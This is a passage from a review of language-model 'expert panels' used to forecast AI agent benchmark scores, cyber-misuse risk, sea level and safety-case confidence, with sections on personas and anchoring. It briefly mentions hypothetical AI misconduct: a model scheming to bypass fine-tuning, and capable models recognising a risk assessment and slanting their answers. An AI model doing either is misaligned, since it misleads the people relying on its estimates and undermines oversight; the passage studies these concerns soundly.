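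Khan and Prithula's design in *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* might have caught the problem earlier. They have each model restate the task and define its key terms before it gives any scores, and they exclude models that have misunderstood. They also pass on the panelists' reasons word for word and repeat the rounds until the scores agree closely enough. The comprehension check seems well worth copying, but the stopping rule is riskier, because Lorenz and Fritz's Opus panel moved closer to agreement when the specialist abandoned the right answer.

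### Predicting the success rates of AI agents

Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels against known answers from three published benchmarks of hacking ability. The benchmarks test AI agents, each made up of a language model and software that lets it run commands. BountyBench measures how often ten agents succeed at detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in 25 real systems. Cybench tests 20 agents on 40 "capture the flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In CyberGym, 23 agents try to write working demonstrations of 1,507 flaws in open-source software.

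Lorenz and Fritz removed each of the 73 success rates in turn, showed five panelists the remaining rates with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one. They then averaged the five answers.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Opus 4.1 | Mean error, GPT-5.1 (points) | Mean error, Opus 4.1 (points) | Mean error from predicting the other agents' average (points) |
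|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These good results don't depend on one company's model. Two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model tested that does not reason at length before answering, did much worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74 and a mean error of 10.8 points.

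The correlation on BountyBench somewhat overstates the panels' skill. No agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, while several patched around 90%, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing that patching is easier than detection. Predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. The mean errors are a better measure of how much the panels knew about individual agents.

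The panels' average estimates were also well calibrated. When Lorenz and Fritz grouped predictions of similar size, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was between 1.6 and 4.1 points for the two frontier models. On CyberGym, the gap was largest at the top of the scale, where the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. This is worrying because forecasts of AI progress are mostly about systems stronger than any that exist.

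This test used only one round, so the panelists never saw a summary or revised an estimate. The good results therefore support averaging five answers from a well-briefed model, but they are not evidence that the feedback step of a Delphi study helps. The ransom example gives some reason to doubt that feedback always helps.

The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates. Depending on the benchmark, 39 to 80% of the ranges contained the true value. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. The IDEA protocol's rescaling can't correct them, because the panelists didn't state how confident they were in each range.

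Ranges can be even worse when the model has no comparable results to work from. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight models how accurately four algorithms would infer cause and effect from various datasets. The models' ranges contained the true average in 15.9% of 1,664 comparisons. Random ranges contained it 36.5% of the time, and only Claude Opus 4.6 did better, at 39.4%. The score is crude, since a model could reach 100% on three of the four accuracy measures by always answering "between 0 and 1", but the models gave narrower ranges anyway.

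Best estimates also seem to get worse. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict GPT-4's and GPT-4o's benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests alone. Its mean error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 for always predicting the average score. In a small pilot on a subset of the questions, GPT-5 did better than seven PhD students in the field, whose mean error was 19.6 points. GPT-5's predictions clearly captured some of what makes a benchmark hard, but its errors were still about three times those of the panels that could see other agents' results, although the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

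### Reasoning or recall?

Lorenz and Fritz then removed parts of the evidence to see which the estimates depended on. When the agents and benchmarks were anonymous and only the numbers were visible, the correlation within a type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With all the evidence restored, it was 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from revealing the agents' identities, and describing the benchmark made little difference by itself.

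Negative correlations can arise even if the forecaster simply knows nothing about the missing agent. A sensible forecaster in that position will guess something near the average of the other agents, which is lower when the missing agent is a strong one. On Cybench, the other agents average 24.7% if the missing agent is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93%, and 29.3% if it is Llama 3 70B, which scored 5%. Guesses that follow this average will therefore be slightly lower for strong agents than for weak ones.

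This test shows that the panelists used the agents' identities, as any competent forecaster would, but it can't distinguish a model that reasons about an agent's ability from one that has seen the leaderboard. Three other facts are evidence against simple recall. First, BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the stated training cut-offs of both frontier models. Second, although an early version of Cybench predates the cut-offs, the models did poorly when Lorenz and Fritz asked them for each agent's success rate on it without showing them any others. The mean errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, several times larger than when the models had that evidence. Third, when the analysis included only agents whose Cybench results appeared after each model's cut-off, the errors rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus 4.1. Those groups contain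 11 and 8 agents, so this comparison could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

The evidence package may also leak some of the results. Lorenz and Fritz generated the agents' descriptions automatically from published documents, and some of the Cybench descriptions contain hints about performance. The one for Claude 4 Opus includes the phrase "higher success rate" in a comparison with earlier Claude models, and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro includes "lower success". A panelist that reads such a description of the missing agent already has part of the answer. This can't account for everything, because four Cybench agents had no description, including the two with the highest scores, and the CyberGym descriptions mostly cover the agents' design and general abilities. But it would be easy to remove these phrases and run the test again.

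The panelists' written reasons suggest that they mostly estimated the missing agent's rate by comparing it with related agents. Lorenz and Fritz quote one panelist's reasoning about GPT-4o on Cybench. Without names, the panelist noticed that the visible rates rose in rough steps and guessed 32.5%. With names, it ranked GPT-4o below Claude 4 Opus and above o3-mini, and guessed about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz call both estimates reasonable. The second is better argued, but only slightly closer to the published rate of 12.5%. Errors of this size were unusual, but the example shows that the quality of an estimate's reasons is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

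Language models can predict an AI model's benchmark scores from those of similar models, but simple statistics may be nearly as accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model largely determine all its scores. The first number is roughly the model's general ability. They hid some of the scores and had GPT-5.5 predict them from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it could not. A statistical method that used neither names nor a language model had a median error of 4.63.

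Names therefore improved the result by a little over a point in that experiment, and some of that gain may have come from memory of published scores. Lorenz and Fritz also did not compare their panels with anything like the statistical method, which is a much stronger baseline than the main one they used, the average of the other agents. Their results are good evidence that a language model can fill a gap in a table of similar systems, even when it has not seen the answer, but someone estimating the probabilities in a risk model rarely has such a table.

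### A test on sea level

Lorenz and Fritz also applied the full two-round procedure outside AI. They repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Nobody knows the answers yet, so this tests agreement with experts, not accuracy. The five new personas included a glacier specialist, an ice-sheet modeller and an expert on ancient climates.

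For 2050 under strong warming, both models' panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. Lorenz and Fritz say the panels track the human medians at near-term dates, which seems generous in this case. For 2300, the GPT-5.1 median was still about half the human median, while the Opus median was much closer to it. The two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The 2019 study could have been in the models' training data, but the models did not simply repeat its results.

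When Lorenz and Fritz ran the GPT-5.1 panel again with newer measurements, its medians fell by 11 to 28%. For 2300 under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Yet in the few years after 2018, each ice sheet's contribution to sea level had departed from its earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, which is less than the measurement error.

Lowering the estimate makes sense if the earlier one implied that the ice would be melting faster by now. But 237 millimetres is a large cut to a forecast for 2300 based on a few uneventful years, and Lorenz and Fritz do not justify its size. An analyst can rerun the panel whenever new data arrives, but someone still has to judge whether the forecast changed by the right amount.

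### Do personas matter?

Human panels vary because their members know different things. Scalable Delphi relies on personas for this variety, but they add little. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. The mediator's summary then cut the difference between personas to 0.5 points. In a separate study of malware, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security-expert personas with five uniform "superforecaster" personas, which moved the panel's averages by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The true answers are unknown in both studies, so the personas could have made the estimates more or less accurate.

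In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested whether personas affect accuracy. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas, all with some expertise in European monetary policy, and had each one forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They also ran the same prompt without a persona 100 times per round. The average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.31).

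The personas also barely disagreed with one another. For inflation in the current year, the middle half of the human forecasters typically spanned 0.2 percentage points, while the middle half of the personas typically all gave the same forecast. Memory may partly explain this, because 44 of the 50 rounds fell within GPT-4o's training period, and a model that partly remembers the outcome will give similar answers whatever persona it has.

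Iadisernia and Camassa note that an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues found the opposite, that removing the personas made forecasts for the equivalent US survey less accurate. Hansen and colleagues had written their personas by hand from the education, employers and jobs of the survey's real participants. These details might provide useful information that a generic description of an economist lacks, but nobody has established that this explains the difference.

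Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect a persona to add knowledge. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas improved some kinds of writing and reasoning but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The shortest persona did the least damage. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Inventing a colourful biography for each panelist therefore risks lowering performance for an uncertain benefit.

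The limited direct evidence from forecasting tournaments supports the same conclusion. Metaculus twice tried combining forecasts from several personas, once with an informal bot in early 2025 and once in an unpublished experiment with a sample of only 30. Neither found more than a slight improvement. A prize-winning bot maker in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament also called using multiple personas a mistake.

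Different base models seem to be a better source of variety than personas, and Khan and Prithula built their panel from Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 instead. They used it to decide how much protection students, data and institutions deserve in rules for AI in education. That question has no correct answer, so their study can't show whether the variety improves accuracy. Using different base models does at least make disagreement more informative. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between base models, because the final spread within one model's panel is usually too narrow.

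## Do panels of models agree with human experts on the risks of AI misuse?

Lorenz and Fritz designed their panels to supply numbers for risk models, which break a harm down into a chain of events. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, risk is the product of how often someone starts the chain, how likely the whole chain is to succeed, and how much damage follows. For one type of cyberattack, this gives

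expected yearly damage = criminal groups × attempts per group per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of each step's probability of working, given that the earlier steps worked. If 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

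Nobody can measure most of these numbers. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Analysts also want to know how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that may not exist yet. Researchers can test whether people complete a step of an attack more often with AI help, but such experiments are expensive and cover only today's systems. Analysts therefore ask experts, who have to estimate each number again for every level of AI ability.

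### Two human studies

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of such a chain, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malicious software. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed them five Cybench puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's probability of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve. The study used a fast version of the IDEA protocol, with seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for revision.

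Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding what was asked. The other five experts' estimates implied a probability of 30 to 35% with the AI of early 2025, and 40 to 65% with an AI that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 93% on Cybench, which comes close to meeting the second condition.

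The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real operations are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals would know how to use the AI well. More data on how well AI systems solve puzzles would not have settled this, because the groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure.

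The AI risk organisation SaferAI then extended the method to whole chains. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models and asked human experts about one of them, in which a moderately skilled criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The researchers asked each expert to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving ranges and written reasons, and to revise the estimates after a workshop run by superforecasters. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

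Some experts made mistakes. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels. Human panels have answered similar questions about biology, as in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but the direct comparisons between human and model panels on misuse are about cyberattacks.

### Similar probabilities, different totals

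SaferAI relied on a language model for the other eight scenarios, so it first compared the model with the experts on the ransom scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the same quantities under five personas, in a single round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. The experts also predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

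Both results can be true because the risk is calculated by multiplying the estimates together. If two of the quantities are 70% too low, their product is 9% of what it should be (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), even if every probability is exactly right. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that two panels agree about the risk.

The model also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task. This was inconsistent, because the prompt explained that the attackers' AI could do every easier task as well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that the model may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. They add that the experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers.

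A less obvious problem lies in the ranges. The experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, whereas the model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. This affects the totals because the analysts fit a curve to each range and use its mean, which is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the most likely value is 20 and the range without AI runs from 10 to 100, which gives a mean of 31.7. If the model keeps the most likely value at 20 but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean falls to 20, and the expected harm drops by more than a third.

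Something like this happened in SaferAI's results, where total risk in two of the eight scenarios without human estimates was lower when attackers used current AI than when they used none. Murray, Quarks and colleagues attribute this partly to model-generated reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical. One expert had reviewed all the model's values for implausible answers, but a check of individual values can easily miss an effect that appears only when the analyst combines them.

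In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader questioned this way of estimating risk and proposed asking experts directly about total damage. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, he argued, they must disagree with the structure of the model, and multiplying their answers hides this. The structure also leaves out important reactions, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses making companies improve their defences.

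SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that broad ones let each person imagine a different scenario. It would like to try both approaches. The objection seems right about the totals, but a direct estimate would not show which step a safeguard should target.

### Other models on the same questions

Lorenz and Fritz put the questions from both human studies to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the ransom study, so the check was not fully independent. But both human studies came out after the models' training cut-offs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the experts' answers.

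On the question about malicious software, both models' estimates were closer to Group A's than Group B's were. The two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points and Opus by 12.8. Opus's estimates were usually higher than Group A's.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts disagreed with each other and the models were closer to Group A, the more alarmed of the two groups. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Group A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B, and Opus was probably almost 30 points above Group B. For the hardest puzzle, the four panels' averages ranged from 38% to 82%.

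The 25% baseline in the instructions also makes some agreement almost automatic. On the easiest puzzle, the seven experts' final answers ranged from 25.5 to 30%, so repeating the baseline would have differed from them by only 2.7 points on average. The harder puzzles are a better test. The models differed most from the experts on one of these, estimating 51 to 61% where the experts estimated 30 to 39%. One expert had remarked that this puzzle was more tedious than creative, and Lorenz and Fritz suggest that its long solving time may have made it look harder than it was.

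In the ransom study, the models' probability estimates were again close to the experts', but their estimates of counts differed much more. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI, and its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
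| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus implied about 13 times as many attempts as the experts did, and 19 times as many as GPT-5.1 did. But in SaferAI's test, Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus, usually gave lower estimates of such quantities than the experts. An analyst therefore can't correct language models' counts by scaling them all up or down.

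The written reasons don't explain the gap. Both models said that law enforcement and a crowded criminal market would limit growth, but GPT-5.1 put the limit at about 2.7 times the current number of groups and Opus at about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort all 1,862 written reasons, human and machine, by the kinds of argument they used. After accounting for the panel and the question, the kinds of argument explained less than 2% of the variation in the estimates. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons are sensible would probably approve both models' estimates.

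### The ransom payment

The average ransom was a special case because much of the disagreement came from the question. The evidence sheet allowed two readings, and most panelists started from the average over all victims, $165,000, while the human experts all used the average over those who pay, $550,000. These are the first-round medians, in thousands of dollars.

| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
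|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 220 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 575 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded question | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded question | 575 | 1,000 |

A reader of the original answers alone might have concluded that the models expected AI to cut ransoms by two thirds. The reasoning records revealed the misunderstanding. All five GPT-5.1 panelists had identified the inconsistency in the sheet, and at least one showed its multiplication in its written reasons. The Opus panelists left their multiplication out of their written reasons, so anyone running such a panel should also keep the longer reasoning records.

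The language models' interpretation was defensible, because the question asked for the average ransom over successful attacks, and most victims pay nothing. A risk model should use $550,000 if it has a separate step for whether the victim pays, and $165,000 if it doesn't. Using the wrong figure changes the expected ransom by a factor of 3.3.

Rewording the question closed most of the gap. In Lorenz and Fritz's main comparison, GPT-5.1's estimates after the rewording were within 6% of the experts' median at every level of AI ability. Opus's estimates were close to the experts' median at the lowest level but rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest, which reflects a real difference in the predicted effect of AI.

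Researchers can find and fix a bad question in an afternoon when using a panel of models, which is an advantage over a human panel. But Lorenz and Fritz investigated this question because the models disagreed with the experts. If the models and experts had misread it in the same way, their numbers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

Errors can also cancel out. Opus's estimates on the original question started too low and then rose too steeply, so at the highest level their median of $575,000 was closer to the experts' $750,000 than the reworded question's median of $1 million. An analyst who compared only that level would have preferred the faulty question.

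### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used its panel of 50 GPT-4o-mini experts to estimate the probabilities of possible flaws in such an argument. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 points. The final average gave more weight to panelists whose answers had changed least between rounds, whether or not those answers were accurate.

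The researchers first tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's stated training cut-off. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, even though the crowd's forecasts were taken just before each question closed and some could draw on more than six months of extra news.

However, the panel's probabilities were also less extreme than the crowd's, and good calibration alone does not mean the panel was more accurate. The panel tended to be wrong on questions where its members disagreed more (p = 0.053), which is a more useful finding if it holds up.

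The panel then considered eight possible flaws in an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and bypasses fine-tuning (a further round of training). Over ten repeat runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is fairly repeatable. But nobody knows the right answers, and success on general news questions is a poor substitute for checking the estimates against them.

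Safety cases also need more precision than this. If an argument depends on seven independent claims, 95% confidence in each claim gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. To reach 95% for the conclusion, each claim needs a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. That allows 0.7 percentage points of doubt about each claim, far less than the panel's estimates vary from run to run. The variation would probably be smaller for claims close to certainty, but the researchers doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for a claim about the future.

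### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the true chance of an attack succeeding is 30%, but published reports make such attacks look easier than they are. Experts who have read the reports estimate 50%, and the estimate from a model trained on the same reports is 52%. The estimates are within two points of each other, but both are at least 20 points too high. Comparing them can't reveal the error they share, because it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

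Experts and models probably share such errors. Both draw much of their information about cybercrime from the same security companies and government agencies. In these studies they also had the same baseline figures, evidence and list of steps. The training cut-offs make it unlikely that the models copied the experts' answers, but they don't make the two sources independent.

The two groups of experts in the first study were 16.6 points apart, so at least one of them was wrong by an average of at least 8.3 points, whatever the true probabilities are. GPT-5.1's closeness to Group A is a good sign only if Group A was accurate.

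Agreement is still useful for a narrower purpose. If a model reliably answers as a particular kind of expert would, an analyst can use it when those experts are unavailable, accepting that it will share their errors. The evidence supports this use reasonably well for probabilities in the one ransom scenario, but not for counts. Extending it to SaferAI's other eight scenarios is a guess.

Experts on risk modelling are divided about using language models as simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom were uneasy about using simulated experts with so little validation. There was also strong interest in finding out whether simulated experts work, because very few people understand both AI and the dangers in question, and their time is expensive. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so they have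 a stake in the answer.

The most distinctive concern Jackson and colleagues raise is circularity, since the system estimating the danger is of the same kind as the system being assessed. They warn that more capable models might recognise such an assessment and slant their answers. The results so far don't look like a consistent attempt to play down the risk, because Opus gave much higher counts than the experts while Sonnet gave lower ones. But these studies weren't designed to detect deliberate distortion. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust human experts more, even where models forecast just as well, and recommend combining the two.

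It would be better to check the estimates against events than against experts. For catastrophes this can't be done in time, because the risk model is meant to prevent the event that would test it. Ordinary ransomware attacks happen every year, so parts of the cyber models could be compared with records of real incidents, although those records are patchy. SaferAI says in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it plans to make this comparison but has not yet done so.

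## Do language models anchor on numbers they are shown?

Prompts for model panelists usually contain many numbers. The panel on malicious software started from a 25% baseline, ForecastBench supplies market prices, and in a second round the mediator reports the other panelists' estimates. Any of these could pull an answer towards it, but that is only sometimes a mistake. A forecaster has good reason to move towards the result of a good survey, but not towards the output of a random-number generator. Many experiments on language models don't separate informative numbers from uninformative ones, which makes their results hard to interpret.

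### Measuring the pull

The usual experiment asks the same question in separate conversations, once with a high number and once with a low one. The anchoring index is the shift in the answer divided by the gap between the numbers:

index = (answer after high number − answer after low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means that the numbers had no effect, and 1 means that the answer moved by the whole gap.

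Suppose a researcher asks a model when AI will do most AI research. The prompt mentions 2030 in half of the runs and 2060 in the other half. If the median answers are 2037 and 2046, the index is 9/30, or 0.3.

Whether 0.3 is too high depends on the source of the number. If a forecaster averages their own estimate with the number, the index equals the weight they give the number. For two independent, unbiased estimates, the most accurate average gives the number a weight of

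s² / (s² + n²)

where s is the typical error of the forecaster's own estimate and n is that of the number. Suppose the model's own forecasts are typically off by 10 years and the survey's by 15. The survey then deserves a weight of 100/325, or about 0.31, so an index of 0.3 is almost exactly right. If the number came from a roulette wheel, the right index is 0. The survey also deserves less weight if the model's own estimate already draws on it, because otherwise the model counts the same evidence twice.

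### Experiments that mix hints with noise

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models, testing 11 in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords), then asked for the actual figure. For another 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine result before asking what a pelican weighs. They usually ran each version 100 times, and counted a question as anchored if the shift in answers was both statistically significant and large.

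By that standard, the models anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The smallest models did worst, and the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best. On the higher-or-lower questions, the average index was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people.

However, the number in a higher-or-lower question can be a real hint, since people seldom ask whether a quantity exceeds an absurd figure. GPT-4o anchored on 37% of higher-or-lower questions but only 13% of questions with an irrelevant number. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 33% and 5%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of question had different thresholds for what counted as a large shift. Huang, Bie and colleagues also used absolute values, so a shift away from the number raised the index as much as a shift towards it.

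Researchers disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* that opening prices influenced models playing buyers and sellers much as they influence people, though reasoning models were less affected. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a pricing experiment with five models, in which GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13% and GPT-4.5 about 6%. The other three gave the same price every time, whatever number they were shown. The experiment used only one scenario, with 20 runs per condition.

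Lou and Sun reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), where the stronger GPT models consistently followed the hints. The answers moved away from the hints in only 11 of 162 comparisons. But the hints included facts and expert opinions, and a model that uses an expert's opinion is not necessarily making a mistake. The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because stronger models may be better both at using a hint and at ignoring noise.

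*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recorded the probability that six small open models gave to every answer from 0 to 100%, not just their final answers. The prompts repeated a famous human experiment in which a roulette wheel lands on 10 or 65 before a question about countries in the United Nations. Further prompts varied the countries and the numbers. The higher number usually raised the average answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

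Valencia-Clavijo then divided each prompt into four parts, ran all 16 combinations of them, and calculated how much the part with the number contributed to each answer's probability. That contribution did not always change in the same direction as the answers, so a shift in the answers is weak evidence about how the model arrived at them. These models are very small and old by current standards, so the method is more useful than the specific results.

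### Random numbers and numbers from a reliable source

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) tested six model set-ups on 50 factual questions with known numerical answers. The prompts gave a number that was either high, at about 1.5 times the truth, or low, at about two thirds of it. They attributed the same number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other.

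Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the answers and numbers, so errors by the same factor count equally for large and small quantities. The table gives the average indices with 95% intervals.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
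| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Random numbers barely changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but when the prompt described the same numbers as coming from a reliable source, the answers moved nearly halfway towards them. Sonnet's index of 0.49 means that its answers were about 1.5 times as large after the high number as after the low one. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support any conclusion.

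This is good news about recent models, but they may have resisted the random numbers partly because they didn't need them. In a preliminary check on ten questions, the GPT, Claude and Gemini models could already answer correctly 70 to 85% of the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the "reliable" numbers did move most of these models. Still, the resistance may not carry over to questions such as when AI will do most AI research, because nobody knows the answer and uncertainty seems to affect anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong.

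The shift towards the numbers labelled "reliable" is not obviously sensible either. All of those numbers were wrong, and the models gave them substantial weight because of a label they could not check. A panel will probably also give a weak survey substantial weight if its briefing describes the survey as authoritative.

### What reduces anchoring

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the number. According to Jhang's summary of earlier research, neither this nor step-by-step reasoning worked in Lou and Sun's experiments. A similar instruction worked better in Jhang's related test of hindsight. Jhang described an everyday situation and its outcome to the models, then asked how likely that outcome had been beforehand. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities were about 46 points higher than when it did not know the outcome. When Jhang told it to set the outcome aside,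 they were 2 points lower than when it did not know.

GPT-6.1 Sol probably shifted by 46 points because it misread the question as being about what it now knew. If so, the instruction worked mainly by clarifying the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted by only about 1 point without the instruction and by −3 points with it, so the instruction made it overcorrect slightly.

General warnings against bias have a poor record. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions, using four models that were current in late 2024. The prompt that warned against anchoring changed the average Brier score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also produced the most cautious forecasts of any prompt, on average 11.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. The questions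 contained no planted anchors, so the study tested whether the warning improves ordinary forecasts, not whether it keeps a model from anchoring on a number it is shown.

Two of their other prompts asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events, or how many of 100 similar cases would end in a yes. In effect, these prompts tell the model to anchor on an informative number. They improved the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014 in the main analysis, but these improvements were not statistically significant. The improvements were slightly larger and significant in a simpler analysis, but the main analysis is more trustworthy because it accounts for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly.

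Some elaborate prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from a prior probability and updating it, worsened the score by 0.030. A prompt written by superforecasters, which had the models work through conditional odds, worsened it by 0.023 in a follow-up study that included two early reasoning models. None of the combined prompts in that study reliably helped.

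*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompts meant to reduce bias could backfire. They lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgment tests, but the set mixed anchoring with other biases, such as neglect of base rates and reluctance to abandon sunk costs, so the result doesn't show the effect on anchoring alone. Altering the models' internal activations reduced biased answers by 26 to 32%, but this requires access to the weights and sometimes damaged one model's other abilities.

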